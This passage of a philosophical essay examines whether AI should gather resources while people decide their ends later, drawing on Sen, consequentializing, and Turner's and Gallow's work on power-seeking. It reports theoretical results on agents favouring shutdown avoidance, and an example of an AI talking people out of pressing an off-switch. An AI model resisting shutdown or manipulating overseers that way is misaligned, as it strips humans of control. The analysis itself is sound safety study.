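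Making money can also have some of the value of a game. Hurka observes that it hardly matters in itself whether people drink Coke or Pepsi, yet winning a market can take great skill, and some business people value that skill for its own sake. A founder who loves building companies may most want to keep the work of gathering resources, which the decide-later plan treats as a chore to hand over to AI.

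### When only one person will do

Anyone who manages something difficult can have an achievement in Bradford's sense, but some goods depend on a particular person. Kauppinen mentions a parent who has to find the willpower to make breakfast every morning. This takes little skill, and a machine could probably make a better breakfast. Jason Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) describes a theory of well-being that explains what the parent would lose by leaving it to the machine. On this theory, a person's life goes better when she knowingly realises something she values through her own activity. If she meets a sick stranger on a train and later hears that he has recovered, as she hoped, her own life has not gone better in this respect, because she did nothing to help him. A mother whose AI brought up her son very well would be in a similar position, and her son might also have wanted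 her there.

Apologies depend even more strictly on who makes them. Suppose a man insults his brother at their father's funeral. An AI assistant could write a better message to the brother than the man could, and if the man means what it says and sends it, he has apologised. If the assistant sends it without telling him, the brother has not received an apology, though he may be just as comforted until he finds out. Only the man can give him one, whatever resources others have, because he is the one who insulted him.

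Some decisions have to be made by a whole group. If an AI could predict every citizen's vote without error, and officials therefore cancelled an election and installed the predicted winner, the country would get the same government, but its citizens would not have chosen it. Paul Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, argues that theories centred on outcomes have trouble explaining what is wrong with this. They imply that a citizen has hardly any reason to vote even in a normal election, because one ballot almost never changes the result.

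Hurley thinks such theories confuse wanting to act with wanting it to happen that one acts. A woman who wanted only for her voting to happen could have a hypnotist send her to the polling station. If she wants to vote, she wants to consider the candidates and choose one for her own reasons. A theorist might include her choosing for those reasons in the outcome, but that raises separate problems. Hurley makes a similar complaint about theories of tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injured them. Some theorists see tort law as a way to set prices that discourage harmful behaviour. He thinks it lets victims hold wrongdoers to account, which is something the victims do and not just a payment they receive.

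### An argument against the plan

These views can support an argument against the decide-later plan:

1. People value some activities for their own sake, and some acts because a particular person does them.
2. People do not get these goods merely by receiving the result or by feeling as if they had done the thing.
3. Under the decide-later plan, AI does some of these things in people's place while they wait.
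4. Resources that people hold afterwards cannot make up for what they did not do.
5. So people who follow the plan lose something they value, even if they keep all their influence.

Premise 1 is hard to deny as a description of people, although surveys and experiments are needed to show how common and how strong such values are. A hedonist could accept that people have these values but say they are mistaken about what is good for them. Premise 2 is true almost by definition of winning a game or making an apology. It is only partly true of a parent's care, since a child with an excellent robot nurse still gets much of what the parent wanted for her. It is also only partly true of research. Someone who would let patients die so that a human could find the cure has badly misjudged the value of discovery. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people lose something, not that they lose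 more than they gain. Hurka allows that a Utopia without real farmers and doctors could still be better on balance than a world that needs them.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on how people carry out the plan. In Christiano's version, they go on raising children and arguing about how to live, and they don't need AIs to apologise for them in order to keep up with rivals. They do need AIs to earn money and make discoveries, and may need them to govern. People could reserve some of this work for themselves and accept a smaller share of future influence, much as they might spend part of their savings on living well. Work that others depend on is harder to reserve, since patients will want a cure as soon as anyone, human or AI, has one.

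The most serious objection, which is to premise 4, is that people can do most things later. The climber can climb next summer, and the founder can start a company once the competition is over. This includes Aristotle's activities, even though they are never a means to something later. Setiya's *How Schopenhauer's Thought Can Illuminate a Midlife Crisis* describes their value as realised here and now, not deferred to the future, but "now" is whenever someone does them. A walk in thirty years' time will be as complete at every moment as a walk this afternoon. A woman with forty healthy years ahead who gives up walking for ten of them has thirty years of walks left. If the resources she gains by waiting give her ten more healthy years, she has forty again. She can accept everything Aristotle and Setiya say about walking and still think she has lost nothing.

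She has lost something only if she cared about those particular ten years, or about something that was possible only then. Her son needed breakfast when he was six, and he won't be six again. A man can apologise to his brother years late, but not after his brother has died. Once an AI has cured a disease, no person can be the one to cure it, though it would be monstrous to keep the disease going so that someone could. A country can hold another election, but that won't change who governed it last year.

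Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands. A weaker version, that people can do some of the things they value only during the time they would spend waiting, is true and still supports the conclusion for anyone who would have to give those things up. But these things can't wait because a child grows up or a brother dies, not because their value lies in the doing. The climb is valued for the doing and can still be postponed. The dying man's trip to the sea has to happen soon, although he doesn't mind who drives him.

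## Counting the process as part of the outcome, and whether resources then still serve every end

Someone defending the decide-later plan might think the planner can describe each outcome together with its history, and so has no need to sort climbs from apologies. For example, "she is on the summit, having walked up" is a different outcome from being there after a helicopter flight, and she can rank the first above the second. Once every description includes the history, process-based values rank outcomes as well. Resources help people reach the outcomes they prefer, so resources ought to serve these values too.

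Philosophers and economists have worked out the first half of this argument in detail, and it mostly succeeds. The second half is weaker, because the best general reasons for expecting resources to serve almost any end depend on leaving people's own acts out of the description of the outcome.

### The best chair at the party

Amartya Sen introduced the standard terms for this redescription in 1997. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush to grab it himself. In another, someone who prefers mangoes to apples may leave the last mango in the basket, yet be very pleased if another guest insists that she take it.

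Sen calls the final distribution of chairs or fruit the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to that distribution, especially who did the choosing. If the guest ends up in the best chair, the culmination outcome is the same whether he rushed to it or the host took him there, but the comprehensive outcomes differ.

An economist who recorded only culmination outcomes would think the woman at the fruit basket inconsistent. She takes an apple from a basket with one mango and two apples, but a mango from a basket with two of each. Her choices fail a standard test of consistency, which requires someone who picks an option from a large menu to also pick it from a smaller menu that still contains it. They pass once the economist lists "a mango, with one left for the others" and "the last mango" as different outcomes. Her preferences include good manners,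 so she chose what she liked best both times.

In *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, Qizilbash (2021) collects further cases from Sen's work. A presidential candidate who says that what matters is to win fairly is seeking a comprehensive outcome. A man on hunger strike may be as badly nourished as a man who is starving, but the hunger striker could have eaten. To tell the two men apart, a description has to include what they were able to do as well as what they did.

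In another case, which Qizilbash adapts from Sen, a woman and a man have the same opportunities except in how long they can expect to live. Without discrimination, she can expect 77 years and he 71, because women have a biological advantage. With discrimination against her, each can expect 74. The total is 148 years either way, so someone who looks only at the years and wants them to be equal will prefer the world with discrimination. Including the discrimination in the outcome gives them a reason to prefer the other world, but they still have to decide how much fairness is worth compared with equality.

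Even specialists have been confused about whether this makes Sen a consequentialist, roughly someone who judges acts by their outcomes. The economist Kotaro Suzumura wrote in 2000 that Sen was still working within consequentialism, and later that Sen's approach had a non-consequentialist basis. Qizilbash resolves this by distinguishing narrow consequentialism, which considers only culmination outcomes, from broad consequentialism, which considers comprehensive outcomes. Sen found the question of the label "rather uninteresting". But how much counts as part of an outcome matters a great deal to anyone planning on other people's behalf. An assistant that tracked only culmination outcomes would grab the chair for its user and count that as a success.

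### Any rule can become a ranking

Moral philosophers call the general method for this consequentializing. They take a theory in which an act's rightness depends on something other than its outcome, and look for a ranking of outcomes that makes the same acts right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the Ten Commandments as an example. A believer may hold that lying is wrong because God forbids it. The consequentialist counterpart is that lying is wrong because an outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment ranks below one in which she breaks none.

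A theory that permits some acts and forbids others can be converted into a ranking of outcomes by placing the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. This ranking reproduces the theory because the theory was used to construct it.

Some moral verdicts can be explained by ranking outcomes only if the ranking differs from person to person. Most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so on an impartial ranking Abe should break his. Consequentializers answer that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, and so should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. A bystander has no reason to share that ranking. Rankings must also differ when a good depends on who provides it. A father who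 wants to be the one sitting with his sick daughter ranks the outcomes differently from her nurse, although both want the girl to get well.

Critics complain that this is too easy. Robert Nozick was among those who found such theories gimmicky, and the same method works just as well in other directions. A utilitarian, who wants as much pleasure as possible, can become a Kantian by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Jamie Dreier accepts the point and concludes that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty, because a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only as 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

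If Dreier is right, counting the process as part of the outcome can't help the plan to choose ends later, because it changes only how the value is described. Listing "the man apologises to his brother himself" as an outcome doesn't let anyone else bring that outcome about.

The recipe may not always work, either. Campbell Brown points to theories on which every available act is sometimes wrong. An ordinary ranking always has at least one outcome at the top, so it always permits some act. A consequentializer could use a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but Brown doubts that this is legitimate. Dreier replies that no plausible theory ever forbids every available act.

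Other critics say that the ranking gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong. In Christopher Howard's more recent version, the mafia will kill five strangers unless a woman kills a sixth. If she refuses because she prefers outcomes in which she hasn't killed anyone, she seems mainly concerned with her own innocence, when she ought to be thinking of the man she would be using. Defenders reply that the man's value can explain why she ought to have that preference, and the preference can then explain why the killing is wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a reason can come ultimately from him even if it depends on her preferences.

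This reply seems good enough to keep the theory consistent, but the dispute also matters in practice to anyone who gives an assistant a ranking. Seth Lazar doesn't believe that outcomes are what make acts right, but he consequentializes his own moral theory anyway so that he can use decision theory to work out what to do under uncertainty. An AI that manages someone's affairs would need something similar. The ranking specifies which histories are better but not why. Someone who knows that the man owes his brother an apology because he insulted him can see straight away that a forged letter won't do. An assistant with only the ranking can see this only if somebody has already thought of forged letters and put them near the bottom.

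### The ferry and the three trains

Treating the process as part of the outcome is legitimate but not very informative. Whether resources then still serve every end is partly a matter of counting, and a small example shows how the count can change.

A traveller has a free day and can go to the quay (A) or the railway station (B). One ferry leaves from the quay, for one island, and during the crossing she can sing, read or sleep. Three trains leave from the station, each for a different town. Either choice leaves her three further acts to pick from, but all three lead to the same end state after A and to different ones after B.

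Suppose nobody knows what she likes, so we draw a utility for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the highest utility. Three of the four are at the end of a railway line, so B is best with probability 3/4. Going to the station is a good bet when her tastes are unknown, for the same reason that money is a good present for a stranger.

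Now suppose the random utilities belong to sequences of states, so that she may care about where she has been as well as where she ends up. There are still only four sequences, one through the quay to the island and three through the station to the towns, so B is still best with probability 3/4.

In the final case, she cares about what she does. She can go to the quay and then sing, read or sleep on the ferry, or go to the station and then take one of the three trains. Each of these six sequences of acts gets its own random utility, so each is equally likely to be her favourite. Three begin with A (going to the quay) and three with B (going to the station), so B is best with probability only 1/2, even though the station still leads to more places.

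More trains would not restore the advantage if there were also more things to do on the boat. With 99 trains and 99 things to do on the boat, B is best with probability 99/100 when the utilities belong to end states, and still 1/2 when they belong to sequences of acts. In an intermediate case, she adds a random utility for where she ends up to another for what she does. If both are normally distributed with the same spread, B is best in the original example with probability about 58%.

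### Shuffling the rewards

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has proved much more general results of this kind. They make the idea of instrumental convergence precise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the version that Turner and four colleagues published in 2021. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, and it gives less weight to later rewards. The power of a state *s* is then

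Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. Turner subtracts R(*s*) because power should concern only what the agent can still affect. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

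Turner starts with any assignment of rewards to states, considers every way of shuffling the rewards among the states, and counts how many shuffles favour each option. This means he doesn't need to assume that rewards come from a particular random draw. If the traveller's four end states have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them, and 18 of those put the highest reward at the end of a railway line.

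His theorems cover far more complicated cases. Suppose the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, meaning the same pattern under different names. Then the first state has more power for at least as many shuffles as not and, under some further conditions, moving to it is also optimal for at least as many shuffles as not. A shut-down agent stays in a single state for ever, and a copy of that future is easy to find among those of an agent that is still running. So most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

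Turner later asked what happens when agents care about whole histories. In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the picture. The table compares starting with the first pixel to starting with the second, for a picture of four pixels and an agent that moves three times. An agent that starts with the second pixel survives and has two moves left, with four choices for each. The final picture of a dead agent counts as different from that of a living one, even if the pixels match.

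| What the agent cares about | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Share of shuffles that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 7 | 7/8 |
| The sequence of pictures | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| The sequence of its own acts | 16 | 16 | 1/2 |

As the middle row shows, an agent that cares about history can have even more reason to keep its options open than one that cares only about the end. People's values can work the same way. Someone who wants a forest to be standing in a hundred years might let it burn and replant it, but someone who wants it to stand throughout the century needs the means to protect it every year. Resources are more useful to the second person because her value depends on the path.

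The advantage disappears only in the last row, where the agent cares about its own acts. A dead agent can still choose pixels, and different choices are different sequences of acts even though they have no effect. For every assignment of utilities that favours surviving, swapping the utilities between the two branches gives one that favours dying.

Turner also points out that the last row can be made to look like the middle one by writing the agent's latest act into the next picture it sees. The agent's acts are then part of what it observes, just as the guest's manners are part of Sen's comprehensive outcome, and its utilities are again assigned to sequences of pictures. But there are now 16 such sequences after dying as well, so survival has no advantage. This redescription was supposed to bring process-based values under the general argument for resources, but it removes the argument's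 basis, at least for values that concern what the agent itself does.

### Where the history stops

Steven Byrnes distinguished people remaining in control from people ending up in control, but he had trouble saying exactly which values are about more than the future. He first contrasted preferences over future states with preferences over "trajectories", meaning whole histories. So many commenters misunderstood this that he changed the second term to "other kinds of preferences".

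One commenter objected that preferences over histories are still about consequences in the physical world, and recalled Turner's finding that they can lead to even more power-seeking. Byrnes was using a broader category, which included a preference not to turn left at this moment. That preference ranks every history in which the agent turns left joint last, which is the same recipe the consequentializers use. Both could be right, because the commenter was thinking of values like those in the middle row of the table, while Byrnes's example belongs in the last row.

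This notion is so broad that it again faces the objection that it is empty. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had already observed that any behaviour is optimal for some preference over histories. For example, the restaurant customer who keeps paying to swap his pizza may just enjoy the swapping. Byrnes replied that he was thinking of an AI that compares plans before it acts, not trying to infer preferences from behaviour. The AI gives each plan one score for how many paperclips it will produce and another for how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. It would reject many plans that a pure paperclip-maker would accept, so its preferences have content even if an observer could explain its behaviour in other ways.

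Byrnes allowed that an agent can care about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 and still care only about future states. Another commenter then didn't see why "humans remain in control" wasn't also a preference about the future, since it means that humans are in control at every later time. Byrnes's test was whether a decision depends on what happens while the agent is carrying out its plan, so the distinction depends on how long the plan lasts. The decide-later plan may last for decades. People's lives during those decades are part of the course of action, and a planner who looked only at the situation afterwards would miss them.

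A third objection was that end states contain records. If somebody writes every event in a logbook, a preference about the past becomes a preference about what the book will contain. At one extreme Byrnes considered, the agent can tamper with the book, so it will, and it will end up with a record of things that never happened. At the other, nobody can tamper with the book, so the agent has to make the recorded events happen, and it is more natural to say that it cares about the history. The summit example raised the same problem, because a passenger's perfect false memories of climbing are also a forged record.

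The most interesting objection was that even a complete history may leave out what would have happened if events had gone differently. People who want to be able to switch off an AI care about what would happen if they pressed the switch, even if they never press it. An AI that wanted only a history in which it stops if and when the switch is pressed could get one by talking people out of pressing it. Similarly, two countries might hold elections with the same campaign, votes and winner, but in one of them the officials would have installed him whatever the count. Voters decided who would govern only in the other country, although everything that actually happened at the polls was the same in both.

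A consequentializer can handle this too by counting facts about what would have happened as part of the outcome, as Sen did to distinguish the hunger striker from the starving man. But the description of the outcome, which at first needed only a simple addition, now includes everything the agents did and much that they could have done.

### Random desires and human ones

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studies Sia, a superintelligence whose desires nobody knows. He assumes that observers have no reason to expect one possible world to satisfy her better than another, and that they can't infer anything about the other worlds from how much she likes one. He calls a decision "small world" if the same world could result from two different choices, and "grand world" if each possible world includes the choice she made. He thinks real agents face grand-world decisions,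 because they may care about what they choose as well as what they get. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may not want to take time off to seize resources, even if they would help her calculate faster.

In a single grand-world decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. A bias appears when she makes a sequence of choices. In Gallow's "Take or Wait?", she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are thirty prizes and she must take one of them, the probability that the first is her favourite is only 1/30, so she will almost certainly wait. This is true even though the worlds include her choices. So counting acts as part of the outcome doesn't always remove the case for keeping options open.

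It fails for the traveller because the ferry gives her as many later choices as the station does, though they all lead to one island. The bias Gallow describes is towards having more choices later, which doesn't always mean having more resources or even more safety. He imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if she survives, lets her choose again. All else being equal, random desires can make her much more likely to play the round.

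Gallow also distinguishes whether something is useful to have from whether it is wise to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with many of his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Having more options also has drawbacks, since choosing takes longer and people with fewer options may be resentful. So under the decide-later plan, even people who would be glad to have more resources in thirty years may reasonably object to what they must do, or stop doing, to get them.

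Thorstad has a more fundamental criticism of Turner. He doubts that counting states reveals much about what agents want. In Turner's model, shutdown is a single state with no exit. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, and by Turner's theorem the agent prefers to enter it under most shuffles. One could conclude that most AI systems would choose Dreamland, so the danger of their resisting shutdown would be easy to remove. Or one could conclude that a sensible agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second conclusion, but accepting it means no longer relying on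 the number of states to work out what agents want.

The traveller's odds depend just as much on how we count acts. If we split "singing" into a hundred separate acts, one for each song she knows, there are 102 things to do on the ferry and still only three trains. With random utilities over sequences of acts, the quay is now best with probability 102/105, or about 97%, though only our description of her options has changed. So neither 1/2 nor the earlier 3/4 is a fact about people with process-based values.

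Thorstad's other main objection is that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber who thought kindness terrible, but he denies that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts greatly increases the share of shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He uses this to resist the conclusion that AI systems will probably seek power over people, since training shapes their values too. Turner's theorems don't address how well training does this.

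Human values aren't random draws either, which limits what the ferry and train examples can show about people. A woman who likes singing on ferries probably likes singing on trains, and nobody strongly prefers one meaningless sequence of pixel flips to another. Most of the acts people care about also have needs in common. The climber needs boots, healthy knees and a free morning, while the father at his daughter's bedside needs a house, food and an evening off work. This is a good reason to expect resources to serve many process-based values, but it rests on what we know about people rather than on a theorem about most possible utility functions.

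A few human ideals are closer to the last row of the table. One of Byrnes's commenters gave the example of Achilles, who wants to be the bravest warrior. The bravest warrior doesn't stop to work out the odds. A man who wanted as much fame as possible would weigh his chances of surviving each battle, because he would need to win several to make his name. If Achilles followed the advice to stay alive and choose his ideals later, he would have to give up the ideal he already has.

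So the example helps to show what the decide-later plan relies on, but not that the plan fails. It separates two ways one option can offer more than another. The three towns contain a copy of the island, in Turner's sense, since they are also places at the end of a journey and there are more of them. A copy is enough to make the station the better bet for a traveller with unknown tastes, but it is worth nothing to one who wants to sing on the ferry. She needs the station to offer the very thing she wants, or something she would accept as the same.

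Suppose a bus also runs from the station back to the quay in time for tomorrow's ferry, and she doesn't mind singing a day late. She can then choose B and still get everything A offered, as well as the three towns. B is therefore at least as good for her as A whatever her tastes, and we don't need to assume that they are random. Resources help the climber who can go next summer in the same way.

But the bus helps only because she treats the two crossings as equivalent. If an outcome includes its whole history, they are different outcomes, since one follows a morning at the station and the other doesn't. No history that begins with B is identical to one that begins with A, so a planner who counted every detail could never promise that waiting preserves what people want. The plan works only if there are some differences people don't mind. If she had wanted to sing to her father, who is emigrating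 on today's boat, she would mind the difference, and a ticket for tomorrow's boat would be no use to her.

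## Which goods can be kept for later use

A storable good is one that people can have later in full if they keep enough resources for it. A time-bound good is one that they can have only during a certain period, whatever resources they hold afterwards. For example, if a traveller misses today's ferry, a ticket for tomorrow's is fine if she just likes singing on ferries, but useless if she wanted to sing to her father, who was emigrating on today's.

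It would be convenient if outcome-based values always concerned storable goods and process-based values always concerned time-bound ones, but all four combinations occur.

| | Storable | Time-bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome-based** | A cured disease | A glacier that will melt |
| **Process-based** | A game of chess | Raising one's child |

Outcome-based and process-based values both include some goods that can wait and some that can't. Someone who wants a disease eradicated doesn't mind who finds the cure, and would still get everything they wanted if it happened in 2060. Villagers who like having a glacier above them don't care how it formed or who protects it, but money that arrives after it has melted is too late to save it. Chess players want to play the game, not be given a won position, but they can do that next year. A father who wants to bring up his daughter himself has to do it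 before she grows up.

These short labels can mislead, because people want different things from the same cure. A woman who already has the disease wants to get well, and a cure in 2060 may be no use to her. So the test has to start from what a particular person wants.

### Four questions

Most cases become clearer with four questions:

1. Do the people concerned last?
2. Does the opportunity recur?
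3. Does a later instance replace the earlier one, or only add another?
4. Can resources recreate the conditions?

The people concerned are all those who have to take part. A chess club can outlive all its members because new people can replace them, but a marriage depends on two particular people. Some opportunities, such as those that come every Sunday, recur without anyone's help. Others end because time runs out or somebody else takes them. People can still climb Everest, but the chance to be the first to reach the top ended in 1953.

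Replacing a missed good is easy to confuse with adding another good later. A man who puts off reading *Middlemarch* for ten years can still read it, and the later reading replaces the one he missed. But if he skips dinner every night for a month, eating two dinners a night the next month doesn't make up for the ones he missed. Resources can sometimes bring back an opportunity that would not otherwise have recurred. For example, a music lover who missed a concert can hire the orchestra to play it again if he is rich enough.

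A good is storable if the people involved will still be there later, a later instance would replace the earlier one, and the opportunity will recur or can be recreated with resources. Otherwise, at least part of the good is time-bound.

An outsider could investigate most of this without asking anyone what they want. Doctors can estimate how long a patient will live, and engineers can say whether a building is beyond repair. But whether a later instance of a good would replace an earlier one depends on the person who wants it, so somebody has to ask her while there is still time. This complicates a plan in which an AI gathers resources first and asks its users about their ends afterwards. The AI can safely wait to ask what to do with storable goods, but it needs to know now which goods are storable.

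### A concert, a deathbed and a founding

In January 1975 some 1,400 people in the Cologne opera house heard the pianist Keith Jarrett improvise for about an hour. Millions have since heard the recording, and those who wanted only the music have lost little by missing the concert. A transcription has also been published, so someone with enough money could hire the hall and a good pianist and repeat the concert almost note for note. But the pianist would be reading from a score, which would not satisfy a listener who wanted to be in the room while a musician made the music up. She can wait if she would be happy with another improviser on another night, but not if she wanted to be there on that night in Cologne.

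Time with a dying parent can't be kept for later use. Before the parent dies, money can pay for a flight, a month off work and better pain relief. Afterward, it can't buy more time together or ease the parent's pain, however much it has grown. An AI that took over a daughter's job could give her more time with her father if it paid her its earnings now instead of reinvesting them. This is more a reason to spend some of the AI's resources as it gathers them than a reason not to gather them.

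Founding decisions are harder to classify. A nation can hold a second constitutional convention, but its participants will have grown up under the first constitution and will own property that depends on it. They can found something new but can't make the first founding their own. Resources can't restore the old conditions either, such as the ignorance in which Christiano's Alice and Bob could have promised each other respect.

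The decide-later plan postpones the very large founding decision of what the resources are for. People who hope to take part in that decision may even prefer the plan to its rivals, since an AI that pursued its own estimate of their values would leave them nothing to decide. But adopting the plan is also a founding decision, and nobody can postpone that one. It settles who holds the resources in the meantime and who will have a say at the end. Someone left out of it has lost the chance to take part in that decision, even if she gets a vote in everything afterwards.

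### Being first to prove a theorem

Mathematical problems don't deteriorate with time. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for more than 160 years, and a young mathematician could reasonably leave it until he was ready. As a student, Levent Alpöge secretly planned to work on it decades later, and meanwhile tried to learn every tool that he might later recognise in the problem. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes at length the announcement in which he tells this story.

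The announcement on 20 November 2026 was of a proof that Alpöge, who now works for the AI company Anthropic, had found with the company's AI system, Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed that it passed their checks (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge wrote that he had lost "a principal guiding light", but he also expected something far greater to follow across science.

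No human was closer to the proof than Alpöge, but it isn't clear that he got what he had once planned for. He wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its president said that the rules date from before AI, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

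Other mathematicians who had hoped to prove the hypothesis are alive and can still do so without looking at the code. But each theorem has only one first proof. Later proofs add to it, and money can't make the theorem unproved again. The deadline for being first is unusual because it depends on when somebody else succeeds, not on anything in the mathematics.

Sometimes announcing a result, without writing up the proof, is enough to close off other people's chance at it. The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), describes putting what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, as an informal remark. He had already left academia and founded a machine-learning startup, and he hoped that someone younger would write up the proof. He now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone's incentive to do so. People competing for results have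 always closed off each other's chances in this way, but AI systems can do it much faster. If AI systems on the decide-later plan make discoveries in order to keep up with rivals, the plan itself makes these chances run out sooner.

Mathematicians disagree about how much they lose when AI solves problems for them. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October 2026. One respondent was excited that AI would teach people many new things but disappointed at how many problems they would never get "to be the one to solve". Another had found it exciting to make discoveries personally but could do without it: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." For this second respondent, a theorem is a good that can be kept for later use, and AI provides it sooner.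 A third had used AI to answer several research questions and was glad to see the solutions, but missed the struggle.

About 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Many were worried about jobs and funding, so that figure doesn't measure how much they care about being first. The organisers describe the survey as an informal check of opinion, and nearly everyone replied before OpenAI, another AI company, released solutions to more than 700 open problems on 6 October.

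In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on a website where mathematicians discuss AI, András Juhász of Oxford points out that most solved problems lead to deeper ones. A mathematician who wants to be first at something could therefore wait for the next problem, but only if she can reach some of the new problems before an AI does. Henry Wilton, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called open problems a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or even centuries. He cared a lot about at least thirteen of those on OpenAI's list. A community can use up such a resource in one night and then need a long time to build another.

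Juhász opposes the idea of people keeping some problems for themselves. He compares it to cancer researchers refusing a quick cure because they value the experiments, and to a coachman who responds to the first cars by insisting that the real point of travel was the scenery. The cancer comparison is strong where a result would save lives, but weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Yates doubts that the proof will change many people's lives, at least directly, and delaying it would probably have done the public little harm.

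The practical obstacle is bigger, because a group that wants to keep a problem open needs everybody else to limit their use of AI on it too. One respondent to the survey belonged to a research group that had agreed to tackle its problem in the traditional way, with little AI. A visiting student heard about the work in progress and privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof.

Mathematicians might also stop caring so much about being first. Marcus Zibrowius argues in *Disgusted by AI?* (2026) that their profession has always rewarded new proofs above good explanations, whatever it says about understanding, and that the AI companies are only pursuing what it rewards. In a lecture quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao asked his colleagues to give less weight to solving a problem first and more to explaining it, until a result has "its right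 proof rather than its first proof". Nobody has read all 17 million lines, so a person may still be able to find the right proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

That is a consolation, and the mathematics blogger Persiflage (2026) agrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that people who came for understanding have a lot to look forward to, though those who came for personal glory have picked the wrong time. But a proof can also be understood for the first time only once, and Juhász warns that AI might soon be good at building theories as well. Changing what the profession rewards would also do little for someone who wanted to solve a particular problem herself and never cared about the prize.

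### A child's open future

Raising a child has long involved a version of the decide-later plan. A small child doesn't know what she will want as an adult, so her parents try to leave her free to choose. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended this freedom as a right in his 1980 paper *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. He distinguished a child's rights to food, shelter and care, which she needs now, from what he called rights-in-trust, which adults hold for her until she is old enough to use them. In an example that *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats, a baby can't walk yet, but cutting off her legs now would violate her right to walk later.

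Feinberg applied the idea to the Amish, a Christian community that lives apart from much of modern society. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Leaving school that early suits a child who becomes an Amish farmer, but it makes becoming an engineer much harder for a child who would have liked to be one. Feinberg thought courts should try to let children reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

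The philosopher Claudia Mills replied that parents can't keep everything open, because some options exclude others. To have a real chance of becoming a concert violinist, a girl must start young and practise for hours a day, and she can't spend those hours on gymnastics. Giving her a term of each, and then a term of pottery, doesn't keep both careers open. It gives her a childhood of trying many things, which is a good childhood but only one of several kinds she could have had.

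The Amish case is difficult for the same reason. Someone raised in a city can join a religious community at twenty, but she can't have grown up in one. Modern society offers more options than an Amish village, but it doesn't offer every option the village does.

Feinberg's defenders can drop the demand that parents preserve as many options as possible and ask them to protect the most important ones. Hardly anyone disputes that children should keep their legs and learn to read. But Millum, in *No right to an open future*, doubts that this leaves any distinctive right. He argues that where claims based on such a right are justified, the child's interests or her other, uncontroversial rights already support them. If he is right, the advice to keep options open can't replace a view about which options matter. Planners who want to keep humanity's options open need such a view too, because money,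 land and computing power don't by themselves preserve every option.

The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that childhood is good in itself as well as being preparation for adulthood. A boy whose parents fill every afternoon with lessons may reach eighteen with excellent prospects but have had very little time to play, and he can't use those prospects to get his childhood afternoons back.

But Gheaus thinks that adults also benefit from goods of childhood such as play and unstructured time, and they usually have too little of either. This makes the boy's loss smaller than it first looks, because at forty he can still enjoy a free afternoon. He can't, however, see snow for the first time, or be carefree like someone who has never had to look after himself. Adults whose AI systems earned their money and kept them safe might recover some of that carefreeness, which would be an odd but real benefit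 of the decide-later plan.

The comparison between childhood and the years of waiting is imperfect, because parents decide for a child who can't yet decide for herself, while the adults who would live through the plan already have ends, even if they are unsure what the distant future should be like. That makes it harder to justify treating their next few decades as preparation. The slow, ordinary life Christiano describes partly avoids the mistake the boy's parents made, since it leaves people time to raise their children and enjoy each other's company. An AI that put every spare resource into future influence would repeat the parents' mistake.

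### Longer lives, cold storage and copies

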